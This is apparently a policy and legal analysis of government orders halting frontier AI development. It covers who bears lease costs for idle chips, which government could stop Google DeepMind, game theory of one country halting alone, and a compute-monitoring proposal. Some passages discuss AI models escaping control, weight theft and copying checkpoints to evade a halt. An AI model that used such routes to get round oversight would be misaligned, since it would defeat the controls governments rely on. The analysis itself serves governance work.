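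The court added that it would have refused to enforce the bonds even if the place of payment had been Russia. It called the purpose of the sanctions "as grave as any imaginable" and noted that British policy had the same purpose, according to Fountain Court's *Commercial Court dismisses c. €212 million claim in a significant judgment* (2025).

If Britain agreed with the United States that Calder's model was dangerous, an English judge might refuse to make the Norwegian owner keep the model running. But that wouldn't excuse Calder from paying rent, because paying for idle chips does not defeat the purpose of a halt.

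Ostendorf (2025) argues in *Foreign illegality and English courts* that this second ground has little support in earlier cases and conflicts with Rome I, the EU regulation that determines which law governs a contract and remains part of British law. EuroChem won permission to appeal in September 2025 (Beaver, 2025, *EuroChem Can Appeal €212M Bond Ruling Over EU Sanctions*). Neither Calder nor the owner should rely on public policy to settle a $216 million dispute.

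### Frustration ends the whole lease

Frustration is the English doctrine that ends a contract when a later event makes performance impossible, illegal or radically different from what the parties agreed. It is hard to prove, and a developer may not want it.

The European Medicines Agency, an EU body, had a 25-year lease, starting in 2014, on offices in London's Canary Wharf. After Britain voted to leave the EU, the agency told its landlord that it would treat Brexit as frustrating the lease. In *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019), it argued in the High Court that EU law would stop it from using the offices, and that it would have to pay "double rent" for headquarters in London and Amsterdam.

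The judge accepted that EU law would force the agency to leave Britain but held that it still owed the rent. The lease let the agency transfer the premises, which showed that both sides had considered it might leave, according to HSF Kramer's *Brexit isn't frustrating* (2019). The judge also rejected the agency's claim that it would lack the legal capacity to perform the lease. Even a later incapacity under foreign law would have been irrelevant to frustration, according to Mondaq's *High Courts finds European Medicines Agency lease not frustrated by Brexit*. The agency, which could have owed £500 million, settled the case when it arranged to sublet the space to WeWork (Shoosmiths' *Brexit does not frustrate a lease*).

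Calder's claim would be weaker still, because a 90-day halt would take up about 8% of a three-year lease and Calder could use the chips again afterwards. Frustration cannot pause the lease and then revive it, so a successful claim would end the lease. Calder would stop paying but would lose 40,000 chips that it might struggle to replace.

The *Ralli* rule may be more flexible. Day (2020), in *Contracts, Illegality and Comity*, argues that it is a policy of judicial restraint out of respect for another state's law, not part of frustration. On that view, a court would presumably decline to enforce the illegal promise during the halt and leave the rest of the lease in place.

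### Force majeure depends on the wording

A force majeure clause excuses a party when a listed event outside its control prevents it from performing. English law does not supply one automatically, so the parties have to write it into the contract. Standard cloud contracts commonly list government orders as force majeure but exclude the customer's duty to pay. Under such a clause, the Norwegian owner would be excused if an order stopped it from supplying chips, but Calder would still owe rent if an order stopped only Calder.

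These clauses often require reasonable endeavours, meaning a party must take sensible steps to overcome the problem before relying on the clause. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024) limited this duty. RTI had agreed to pay MUR in US dollars for shipping bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine. When the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company in April 2018, dollar payments were likely to be delayed, and MUR suspended the shipments.

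RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any loss from converting them, but MUR refused. The arbitrators and most of the Court of Appeal thought MUR should have accepted, since it would have lost nothing. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that reasonable endeavours are meant to achieve what the contract promised, and MUR was entitled to dollars.

Suppose Calder's lease did excuse it from paying rent during any halt in Norway, and the owner offered the same number of chips in Sweden. Unless the lease required it to accept a substitute, Calder could refuse them and still owe no rent. A refusal could leave 40,000 usable chips idle.

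A party that needs a government licence should also apply for one broad enough to let it perform the contract. In the *Celestial* litigation, aircraft leasing companies claimed payment from UniCredit under letters of credit (bank promises to pay) connected with Russian airlines. UniCredit had applied for an American licence, but only to process a payment by Sberbank, the Russian bank that had issued the letters. The Court of Appeal did not consider this a reasonable effort, so UniCredit probably could not have relied on American sanctions under the *Ralli* rule (Vedder's *Court cautious on sanctions and letters of credit*). A developer that could get a licence to keep working but applied only for permission to copy its files might likewise lose its excuse for not performing.

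### What if Britain gives the order?

English courts have to apply a British order wherever the work takes place, as long as the order covers it. In Celestial's case, British sanctions suspended UniCredit's duty to pay until it had its British licences, and no interest built up in the meantime.

British sanctions law also protects people who refuse to perform a contract because they reasonably believe that sanctions forbid it. According to the *2024 Celestial Judgment*, this protection blocks claims for losses caused by the refusal, but not claims for debts that were due anyway. The court did not have to decide the point, but its reasoning would matter if Parliament copied the protection into a halt law. An owner that switched off Calder's chips because it reasonably believed the law required it would not owe damages, but Calder would still have to pay any rent due under the lease, because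 rent is a debt.

### American and European law

Under American law, the country that issues the order matters less. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (American Law Institute, 1981) summarises rules that many state courts follow. Section 264 covers a party who can't reasonably perform because of "a domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order". Unless the contract says otherwise, that party is normally excused if it was not at fault, and a temporary obstacle only suspends its duty.

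This would help the Norwegian owner if it feared punishment under the FRONTIER Act, which would extend a halt order to anyone who knowingly helped a developer break it. It would help Calder much less, because the order would not prevent Calder from paying. Calder would have to argue that the halt had destroyed the main purpose of the lease, which is hard to show when the halt takes up only 90 days of a three-year lease. Calder would also struggle to argue that nobody could have expected a halt after Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026.

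Under Article 9(3) of Rome I, judges in the EU may give effect to certain important rules of the country where the contract must be performed, if those rules make performance unlawful. They may do so even when another country's law governs the contract. In 2016 the EU's top court ruled in the case of a Greek teacher at a Greek state school in Nuremberg, whose pay Greece had cut to save money. German judges could not apply the Greek cuts as law, because he worked in Germany, but they could treat them as a fact if German contract law allowed it.

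If the chips were in Norway, a judge in Dublin or Paris could give effect to a Norwegian halt under Article 9(3). The judge could consider an American halt only as a fact, for example when deciding whether Calder had behaved reasonably. If the chips were in Texas, the judge could give effect to the American halt and consider the Norwegian one only as a fact.

### Who bears the $216 million?

Under the English-law lease, with no special clause about halts, the probable results are these.

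| What stops the work | Who bears the $216 million | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Norway closes the data centre | The owner | Supplying the chips is illegal in Norway, so Calder has received nothing to pay for |
| Norway bans only Calder's training run | Calder | The chips are still available for other work |
| The United States orders Calder Inc. to stop | Calder | Supplying the chips and paying rent are both still legal in Norway |
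| Calder stops voluntarily | Calder | Nobody has made anything illegal |

The result is least certain for a closed data centre. Calder agreed to pay "whether used or not", and the owner could argue that this includes chips nobody can switch on. A court would more naturally apply those words to chips that Calder chose not to use. But some equipment leases have a "hell or high water" clause, which makes the customer pay whatever happens. If Calder's contract had one, Calder would probably bear the loss.

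If Norway banned only the training run, Calder could use the chips for something else. If it sublet half of them at $1.50 an hour, it would recover $64.8 million and reduce its loss to $151.2 million. If the United States ordered Calder Inc. to halt, subletting might be the only way to recover anything, provided the lease and American export rules allowed it.

Calder's contracts with its own customers raise the same questions, but with Calder as the supplier. Suppose the United States halted a model that Calder Ireland had promised to Norwegian hospitals. If the contract specified that the model would run in Texas, Calder Ireland could argue that performance had become illegal where it had to take place. If the contract promised only a working service, the hospitals could answer that Calder should have run the model in Norway.

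### Clauses to agree beforehand

A contract can excuse more than the general law does. Cynergy, a British bank, withheld payments from a lender under US sanctions. Its loan agreement excused late payment made necessary by a "regulation". The court interpreted that word to include an American executive order, even though Cynergy did not have to pay in the United States, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Developments in contract*. The clause protected Cynergy from default but did not cancel the debt, so a halt clause needs to cover both timing and cost.

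Calder and the owner could agree on terms like these:

1. A halt order means any binding instruction from a government, regulator or court, in any country, that stops the chips or restricts what Calder may run on them.
2. Calder pays no rent while a halt order prevents the owner from supplying the chips.
3. Calder pays 60% of the rent while a halt order prevents only Calder from using them.
4. If Calder stops without an order, for safety reasons that it records at the time, it pays 60% of the rent for up to 45 days a year, and the full rent after that.
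5. The owner may supply equivalent chips in another country, and Calder must accept them if it can lawfully move its work there.
6. Whoever needs a licence must apply within five days, for permission to do everything the lease requires.
7. The owner must try to let idle chips to other customers, and the two companies share the income equally.
8. A halt suspends the lease. Either company may end it after 180 days.
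9. Neither company owes damages for switching off machines or locking model weights to obey a halt order.

With these terms, a 90-day American halt would cost Calder $129.6 million and the owner $86.4 million, before any income from other customers. Calder's 60% share is negotiable. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and electricity costs $50 a megawatt-hour, switching off all 40,000 for 90 days would save the owner only about $6 million. The owner would still have to repay any loans it took out to buy the chips.

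The owner could reasonably object to sharing the cost of an order caused by Calder's model. It might accept 60% of the rent during a halt on all frontier training, but insist on the full rent if officials acted because Calder had ignored a safety problem. However, officials may not explain their reasons, as Anthropic found in June, so the companies would need an arbitrator to decide who was at fault.

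The reduced rent for voluntary stops matters most for safety. If the Norwegian chips sat idle during a six-week pause, like the one Anthropic announced in November, the rent would cost Calder about $60 million under these terms instead of about $101 million. That is still a lot of money, but Calder's managers would have less reason to keep a worrying model running until a government ordered them to stop. The owner would probably want a higher ordinary rent in exchange.

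A contract clause cannot make an illegal act legal, and a clause that excuses a party for complying with a foreign order might be unenforceable where a blocking statute covers that order. Calder and the owner could still agree in advance how to share the rent, because that does not require either of them to obey the foreign government.

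## Which government could actually stop Google DeepMind's frontier work?

The US government is the only one that could stop Google DeepMind's frontier work by itself. Google owns DeepMind and runs Gemini, its main family of frontier models, from California. Britain could close DeepMind's London offices and forbid the staff there to work on Gemini. By a rough estimate, doing so for a year would delay Gemini by between a couple of weeks and four months. The European Union could remove Gemini from its market, and Taiwan could cut off the supply of new chips, but the work in the United States could continue in either case.

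These answers are uncertain because Google keeps some of the most important facts secret, including where it trains its models.

### How London lost control

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that all three founders resigned as directors of the UK company on 24 January that year, as did the investor Jaan Tallinn. Three new directors joined the board the same day. Hassabis continued to run the lab but no longer had a vote on the company's board.

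DeepMind's managers later tried to regain some independence by proposing a partial spin-out or a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in spring 2021 and left an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives to review DeepMind's work. An independent board might have given DeepMind in London a lawful way to refuse instructions from Google in California, much as American proxy holders can refuse a foreign owner, but DeepMind would still have needed Google's computers.

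In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. The result, Google DeepMind, is a division of Google, not a separate company. The UK company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, still exists, and its directors wrote that the merger "had no impact on the operations of the company". British officials would need to address a halt order to that company and any other companies that employ the London staff.

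### What the UK company owns

A British holding company owns DeepMind Technologies' only share, and two American companies, Google LLC and then Alphabet, sit above it in the ownership chain. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 names two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. One lives in the United States and the other in Ireland, according to CorpSignals' company-data page *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, so police in London could not simply arrest them if the board defied a British order.

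Other Alphabet companies employ all of the company's staff and charge it for them. These staff and related costs came to £1,012 million in 2024. All of the company's £1,325 million turnover came from fees that the rest of the group paid for research and development. Turnover was about 19% higher than administrative expenses, so it earns money as a contractor would, by adding a margin to its costs.

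Google DeepMind's balance sheet lists no cash. The company pools its money with the rest of the group, and at the end of 2024 other Alphabet companies owed it £459 million. Google LLC has promised in writing to support it for at least a year. Lehman's London company was in a similar position and had no cash when its New York parent stopped sending it, although Alphabet is in far better health than Lehman was.

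The company has almost no equipment either. It had written its computers down to zero, and its only other equipment was £176,000 of furniture and fixtures. In 2024 it used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy, an average of about 845 kilowatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 600 AI chips if none of it went to lighting or heating the offices. The large computers that the London researchers use must therefore be on another Google company's books.

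The accounts show that DeepMind Technologies sells research services and has no models listed among its assets, which also suggests that another Google company owns the Gemini weights. This is not proof, because accounting rules often keep research off the balance sheet. The contracts that would settle the question are not public.

### Who runs Gemini, and from where

DeepMind's leadership began to shift before the job titles changed. In June 2025 Google made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, its chief AI architect and announced that he would move from London to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Over the following year Hassabis gave him increasing responsibility for Gemini, according to two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking cited in Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away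 from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026).

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu is the only one of Gemini's joint leaders still at Google (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*).

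Hassabis still works in London, where he advises DeepMind's teams and runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company (The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*). Much of the model team is consolidating at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, while the science work stays in London, according to Parekh's summary of Bloomberg's reporting in *'Plot Twists' in Global AI*. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* reports the same shift, citing a dozen people who know the company. Google has explained the change as Hassabis's choice and has not announced that it is moving Gemini out of London.

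Estimates of the London workforce vary. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) says a proposed union would represent 1,200 employees. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, gives a figure of roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. DeepMind probably has more staff in Britain than either figure. If the £1,012 million covered only 1,200 people, each would cost more than £840,000 a year. At £400,000 each, which would still be generous, it would pay for about 2,500 people.

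### Where the chips are

Google trained Gemini Ultra and Gemini 2.5 each in several data centres, but did not say which ones. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, in the United States, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Most of Google's large data centres are in the United States, but it also has sites in Europe and Asia, including one at Waltham Cross, north of London.

Britain probably doesn't host a large share of Gemini's training. The country has about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for all purposes (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). Most of it was not built for AI, and the government estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030, according to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). In October Microsoft pulled out of its planned AI data centre at Loughton, reportedly because the local network might not have enough power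 until the early to mid-2030s.

Several facts that would matter in a dispute do not appear to be public:

- where Google trains each Gemini model, and on how many chips
- which Google company owns the weights, and which countries hold copies
- how many of the Gemini researchers work in London
- whether anyone in London holds administrator accounts or encryption keys that California could not override
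- how many of Google's AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals without permanent residence

### What each government could stop

The table covers Google's home state, the United States, and the host governments of Britain, the EU and Taiwan, where Google has a data centre and hardware engineers. It assumes each government uses its existing powers, or could pass a law for the purpose within its own territory.

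| | United States | Britain | European Union | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Staff in the US, and London's access to Google's systems | Staff working in Britain | Staff in member states, through national authorities | Google's hardware engineers there |
| Chips | American sites directly, foreign sites through Google | Only those in Britain | Only those in member states, through national authorities | Google's data centre there, and most new TPUs |
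| Weights | Every copy that Google controls | Copies in Britain | Copies in member states | Copies in Taiwan |
| Money | Alphabet's bank accounts and American revenue | Google's British assets | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Very little |
| Sales | Worldwide, through Google | Gemini in Britain | Gemini across the EU | Gemini in Taiwan |
| Effect on Gemini | Stops it | Slows it | Shrinks its market | Slows its growth |

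The EU has the most Google revenue to threaten. The Irish Times' *Google Ireland revenue rises on higher search use* (2026) reports that Google Ireland, which collects most of the group's advertising income from the EU, turned over €95.1 billion in 2025. But the European Commission's power over dangerous models covers Gemini, not Google's search engine, so it could not cut off that income if Google refused to halt. It would have to rely mainly on fines. Alphabet's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $120 billion, so a fine of 3% of annual revenue at that rate would be about $14 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Google would probably withdraw Gemini from Europe rather than pay, and neither withdrawing nor paying would stop a training run in the United States.

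Google Ireland has 5,331 employees, 3,363 of them in sales and marketing. Closing the Irish offices would badly hurt Google's advertising business but have little effect on its research.

Because TSMC makes Google's chips, Taiwan could ban their export, which the EU cannot do. Google would still have the TPUs it already owns, which would keep working for years, so a ban would be much better at limiting future models than at stopping the current one. It might also cut off supply to Google's competitors. Taiwan depends on the United States for weapons, so it would be very unlikely to try this against Washington's wishes.

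### If London orders a stop and Washington does not

If Britain forbade anyone in the country to work on Gemini and the United States let Google continue, Google's American data centres would keep running Gemini for users everywhere except, perhaps, Britain. A training run that used no British machines would lose no chips, and Google would mainly lose the work of its researchers in Britain.

Economists often estimate the effect of losing workers or equipment with a formula called a Cobb-Douglas production function. Applied to Gemini, it is

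output = Pʷ × C¹⁻ʷ

where P is the share of researchers Google keeps, C is the share of chips it keeps, and w is a number between 0 and 1 for how much people matter compared with chips. If Google keeps all its chips, C is 1 and only P matters. With 75% of the researchers and w at 0.7, Google keeps 0.75⁰·⁷, or 82%, of its research output.

Neither London's share of the researchers nor the right value of w is public, so the table tries several.

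| Share of Gemini researchers in London | Output left if chips matter more (w = 0.3) | Output left if people matter more (w = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 93% |
| 25% | 92% | 82% |
| 40% | 86% | 70% |

If output stayed at 82% for a year, Google would end the year about two months behind where it would otherwise have been. The delays in the table range from 11 days to just over three and a half months. For comparison, Albergotti judged in August that Google's models were already about six months behind the leaders at coding.

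Some evidence favours the column in which chips matter more. *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (Bloomberg, May 2026) reports that Google supplies computing power to other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, and that its own AI researchers have had to queue for what is left. If California's researchers are short of chips, they could use the computing time that London gave up.

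The formula treats researchers as interchangeable, but they aren't. If only a few people in London understood an important part of the training system, the first weeks could be much worse than the table implies. Google went through a milder version of this in the summer of 2026, when two of Gemini's leaders left within about two months. By then the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. It is unclear how much the departures contributed to the delay, since at least one came after the model's original launch date.

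Google could also move people to the United States, where the L-1 visa lets corporate groups transfer in managers and specialists. A British order could forbid a researcher to work on Gemini from her home in London, but it would be very hard to enforce once she had moved to Mountain View. Many researchers would not want to move, and some might change employers instead. A long British halt would therefore damage the London unit permanently but Gemini only temporarily.

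### If Washington orders a stop

If the United States ordered Alphabet to stop developing and running Gemini everywhere, and Britain wanted the work in London to continue, Google's administrators in California could shut down the machines abroad and revoke the London logins. The researchers in London would keep their laptops and their knowledge, but would have to replace almost everything else.

Britain's most powerful public supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The hypothetical Calder training run described earlier, which used 100,000 chips for 90 days, would take Isambard-AI about four and a half years if its chips were as fast as Calder's. Its chips are also American, so the United States could block replacements, though those already installed would keep working. Britain could seize Google's building at Waltham Cross, but TPUs need Google's software,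 and Google could lock the machines before the police arrived.

Researchers in London would have no Gemini weights unless someone had stored a copy there that nobody in California could lock. They could instead start from Gemma, a family of smaller models whose weights Google has already published, or from a Chinese open model. Much of the basic software for training on TPUs is also public, but Google's own training code is not.

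If the rest of Alphabet paid DeepMind Technologies the £459 million it owed at the end of 2024, that would cover about five months of staff costs. A broad American order might forbid the payment. Britain would also have to find the staff a new employer, because they work for other Alphabet companies.

London could therefore use government money to keep a strong research group together, and that group might in time build a good model of its own, but it could not continue Gemini. Starting again would be expensive. Fortune (2026) reports that David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. That is less than DeepMind Technologies' staff costs in 2024, and chips on Google's scale would be an additional cost.

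An order based on nationality, like the letter Anthropic received in June, would require Google to get a licence before sending the models named in the order to London, even to an American working there. Google would also need a licence to let foreign staff in California use them, unless they were permanent residents. American staff could carry on training models, so work on Gemini would continue with fewer people. The London unit would stop, or at least lose access to the newest models.

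Google could probably obey such a letter inside the company without shutting the models down, because it has records of its employees' right to work. It could also apply for licences for named researchers, and Commerce cleared Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks. In the meantime, staff in London might be free to prepare data and study older models if the letter named only finished models, but they would have very little to do if it also covered training code.

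### How much influence does Britain have?

Britain's influence over Google comes mostly from the company's staff in London. Google spent more than £1 billion on them in 2024, and it would not have spent that on work it could easily do without. Silver's company shows that investors will fund a new AI lab in London, so a researcher whom Britain barred from working on Gemini could find another job without moving to California. Google could then lose that researcher permanently to a London competitor.

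In May, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed union recognition, mainly because of military uses of the company's AI. One employee told The National that they would discuss "a research strike", or stopping work on improvements to Gemini (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026). Steinhorn reports that organisers want an agreement letting staff refuse certain projects on ethical grounds. If British officials ordered a halt for safety reasons, many of the staff bound by it might agree. But a union of about 1,200 people in London cannot stop the Californian teams, and British law does not protect purely political strikes.

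Hassabis could have more influence than the company's formal structure suggests. He founded the lab, shared a Nobel Prize and still chairs DeepMind, and Albergotti, who has interviewed him several times, says Hassabis is passionate about preventing an AI catastrophe. If he publicly supported a British halt, Pichai and Washington would both have trouble dismissing it as the work of badly informed officials. But he might equally decide that Google should keep going, so a government can't base its power to halt the work on his opinion.

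Britain can also offer or withhold access to its market and its electricity grid. In October, the government announced a Data Centre Covenant that helps "strategic" data centres connect to the grid if they meet tests on matters such as security and local benefits. Ministers could ask for cooperation with halt orders in return for this help. Google might agree to that for a British data centre, but it has little reason to accept terms covering data centres in the United States.

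However, Google has spent the past 18 months moving the relevant decisions out of Britain's reach. The person who runs Gemini lives in California, most of the chips are outside Britain, and the UK company has neither the cash nor the equipment to act on its own. A dispute would also hurt Britain, which, as Smith points out, has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. If Google answered a halt order by withdrawing Gemini from Britain, British hospitals and companies would lose it the same day, while Google would lose one modest market.

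A halt order would also give Google a reason to move the remaining Gemini staff to California, so a second order would stop fewer people. Britain could probably use this power with some effect only once. For a government worried about what Gemini might do, London's researchers are more useful as a source of information than as leverage over Google. They would often learn of a dangerous result long before a British regulator did, and a law protecting them when they reported it would cost Google nothing and give it no reason to leave. British ministers could then take the evidence to Washington, which has the power to stop the machines.

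## What happens when one state halts and another does not?

The developer usually stops in the country that gave the order and carries on elsewhere. If the order comes from its home state, it is more likely to stop everywhere. The developer may try to move the work abroad, but this is difficult. Occasionally the second state orders the work to continue or takes over the local unit. A government that halts its own leading developer probably delays the technology by no more than that developer's lead over foreign rivals. To gain more time, it needs other governments to halt their developers too, and by December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to little more than warning each other about serious incidents.

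### What the developer does next

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that when countries' rules differ, a company can comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity abroad and keep selling to the same customers.

A developer is most likely to stop everywhere when the order binds its parent company, or when it cannot cut off only the people the order covers, as happened to Anthropic in June. Companies sometimes apply one country's rule worldwide to avoid making two products. Apple did so when the EU required USB-C chargers, and no other country insisted on the old connector. Calder might add a safeguard everywhere for the same reason, but it would not stop selling a model everywhere to avoid running two versions, because the lost sales would cost far more.

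If a host state orders the halt, the developer will probably stop only there. Google and Meta left China rather than accept some of its rules, and kept their businesses elsewhere.

A developer may be tempted to move its work when a halt looks long and another country has spare chips. Google scanned books in the United States, where copyright law allowed it, and then showed extracts to readers in Europe. A developer could similarly train a model in one country and sell it in another. But Lancieri and colleagues think companies relocate fairly rarely, partly because governments can extend their laws to cover conduct abroad. Large physical assets also make moving expensive. Calder can send a checkpoint to Texas in an evening but cannot move 40,000 chips that quickly.

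Governments are also limiting where developers can go. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that President Trump said that week he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he enforced that, Calder would have fewer foreign sites to move to. But a small country might invite a halted developer in, since it would gain the investment and share the danger with everyone else.

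The state that has not ordered a halt is likely to intervene only if it badly needs the model and already has the weights, machines and engineers to run it. France had the equivalent, a factory and a workforce, when it requisitioned Dresser France's services in 1982.

### Why the second state might carry on

Suppose two countries each have one leading developer, and each government must decide whether to halt it. If only one developer continues, its country gains 4 points and the other country loses 4. Continuing also creates danger, which lowers both countries' scores wherever the developer is. These numbers are invented. The table shows the first country's score under three assumptions about the danger.

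| First country | Second country | Each active developer costs 3 | Each active developer costs 5 | Any activity at all costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts | Halts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Continues | Halts | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Halts | Continues | −7 | −9 | −10 |
| Continues | Continues | −6 | −10 | −6 |

If each active developer subtracts 3 points, the governments face a prisoner's dilemma. The first government does better by continuing, whatever the second does, and the second reasons the same way. Both therefore continue and score −6, although both would have scored 0 by halting.

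If each developer subtracts 5 points, a government does better by halting whether or not the other government halts. It should halt alone, because the danger its own developer poses to its citizens outweighs the value of the lead to them.

If one reckless developer is enough to cause the whole disaster, each government wants to do what the other does. It will halt if it is confident that the other will, and continue if it isn't. Both could halt without sacrifice, but each needs a way to check that the other has halted.

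Governments may disagree about which column describes the world. AsiaOne reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If he is right, falling behind is a danger, and a lead should earn more points. If the worst danger is that a model escapes everyone's control, a lead is worth much less.

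The table also leaves out how a halted country might act against one that continues. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a world where countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. That threat would make continuing alone less attractive. They rate the risk of war there as high and prefer a coordinated halt, though the ratings are their own judgment.

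### Five months ahead, eight months halted

Suppose Calder is five months ahead of a foreign rival when the United States halts Calder for eight months. If the rival advances at the pace Calder did before the halt, Calder will end the halt three months behind.

More generally, the lead after a halt is

L − h × (r − s)

where L is the lead in months and h is the length of the halt. The rival's speed is r, and s is the speed the halted developer can still manage, with 1 meaning normal progress.

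| During the eight-month halt | Calder's position at the end |
|---|---|
| The rival moves at normal speed | 3 months behind |
| The rival also pauses, for three months | Level |
| The rival moves at half speed | 1 month ahead |
| Calder keeps working on permitted research at 40% of normal speed | About 6 days ahead |
| The rival steals Calder's newest weights on the first day | Up to 8 months behind |

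The rival might slow down if distilling Calder's models had been helping it keep up, but stealing the weights would let it catch up at once. A government that halts a developer should therefore guard the weights more closely during the halt, when the developer might otherwise cut its security staff to save money.

The two stages of an order under the pending FRONTIER Act could together halt Calder for about four and a half months, reducing its lead to half a month. One 90-day renewal would put it two and a half months behind. Officials would face heavy pressure not to renew from anyone who knew that Calder would lose its lead.

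If both companies then moved at the same speed, Calder would stay behind. It would need to work 25% faster than the rival for a year to make up three months. These sums put progress on a single scale, but the rival might be ahead at coding and behind at biology. Outsiders also may not know the size of a lead to within several months.

### Barnett's argument for acting before a halt

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a country that slows AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so lasting restraint needs international verification. The paper is about whether governments will still be able to restrain AI if they later decide they must. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe.

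His plan would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and let other countries check compliance. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, including work on distributed training. People could keep using existing models.

Barnett concentrates on training because stopping people from using a finished model is much harder. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody can yet prove to a rival government that a developer has deleted every copy.

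He lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the ability to impose such a plan. Some are political, such as public dependence on AI or a war between the United States and China. Others are technical, and the hardest to reverse include better training methods and the creation of a dangerous model. Estimates he cites suggest that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years. At the fastest, it would need only one. The range is so wide that a treaty could not fix its computing limit for long.

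Barnett recommends tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing ways to monitor data centres, and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. He also wants the United States and China to start sharing information. He does not call for an immediate halt, but he thinks governments should act early because nobody will know in advance when restraint will become impossible.

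The paper is strongest on what governments cannot undo and less convincing on cost. Barnett calls the current cost of his recommendations relatively small but gives no estimate, and chip makers would probably object to limits on selling to small buyers. Countries without large data centres would also have to rent computing from countries that have them, which would give the governments hosting the chips more power to halt everyone else's work.

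### Does a halt by one country still help?

Some politicians want to stop without waiting for an agreement. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

The lead calculation gives this position some support. While Calder is halted, nobody builds a more advanced model until the rival catches up, which takes five months. An eight-month halt therefore delays the most advanced models by five months. A two-year halt would delay them no longer, because the rival would have taken the lead. Five months is still enough to repair a safeguard, run more tests or open negotiations, and during that time the halted developer cannot cause an accident with its newest model.

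A country that has halted its own companies may also find it easier to persuade others to do the same, because it has made a sacrifice over a danger it believes is real and can show other governments the evidence. On enforcement, Barnett similarly argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be willing to act against countries that refused to halt.

Biological weapons provide a precedent for both sides of this argument. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme, and the treaty had no inspection system that could have exposed the expansion. Nixon's advisers also considered the weapons of limited military use, whereas a government that halted its best AI company would be giving up something it valued highly.

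A short halt by one country is easier to defend than a long one. It makes most sense when the danger comes from one model, the developer has a clear lead, and officials know what they want to fix. Once that lead is gone, the halt still removes one source of danger, but a less careful developer may have the most capable model.

### Could governments avoid contradictory orders?

Prior notice would be the easiest remedy. If American officials warned Norway six hours before halting Calder, Norway could prepare its hospitals and ask for an exception before issuing an order of its own. The warning would have to stay secret, because someone who learned of it could copy a checkpoint in under two hours. In an emergency, notice could come only at the same time as the order.

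Under mutual recognition, each country would enforce the other's halt orders. This would remove the conflict for Calder, but it would let American officials decide when Norwegian hospitals lost a service. Norway could limit the risk by recognising an American order for 30 days and then deciding for itself. It could also refuse unexplained orders like the June letter to Anthropic. Lancieri and colleagues expect cooperation on AI to come in occasional bursts among countries with similar interests. They point out that competition authorities began coordinating after conflicting merger decisions became costly, so a few expensive halt disputes might have the same effect.

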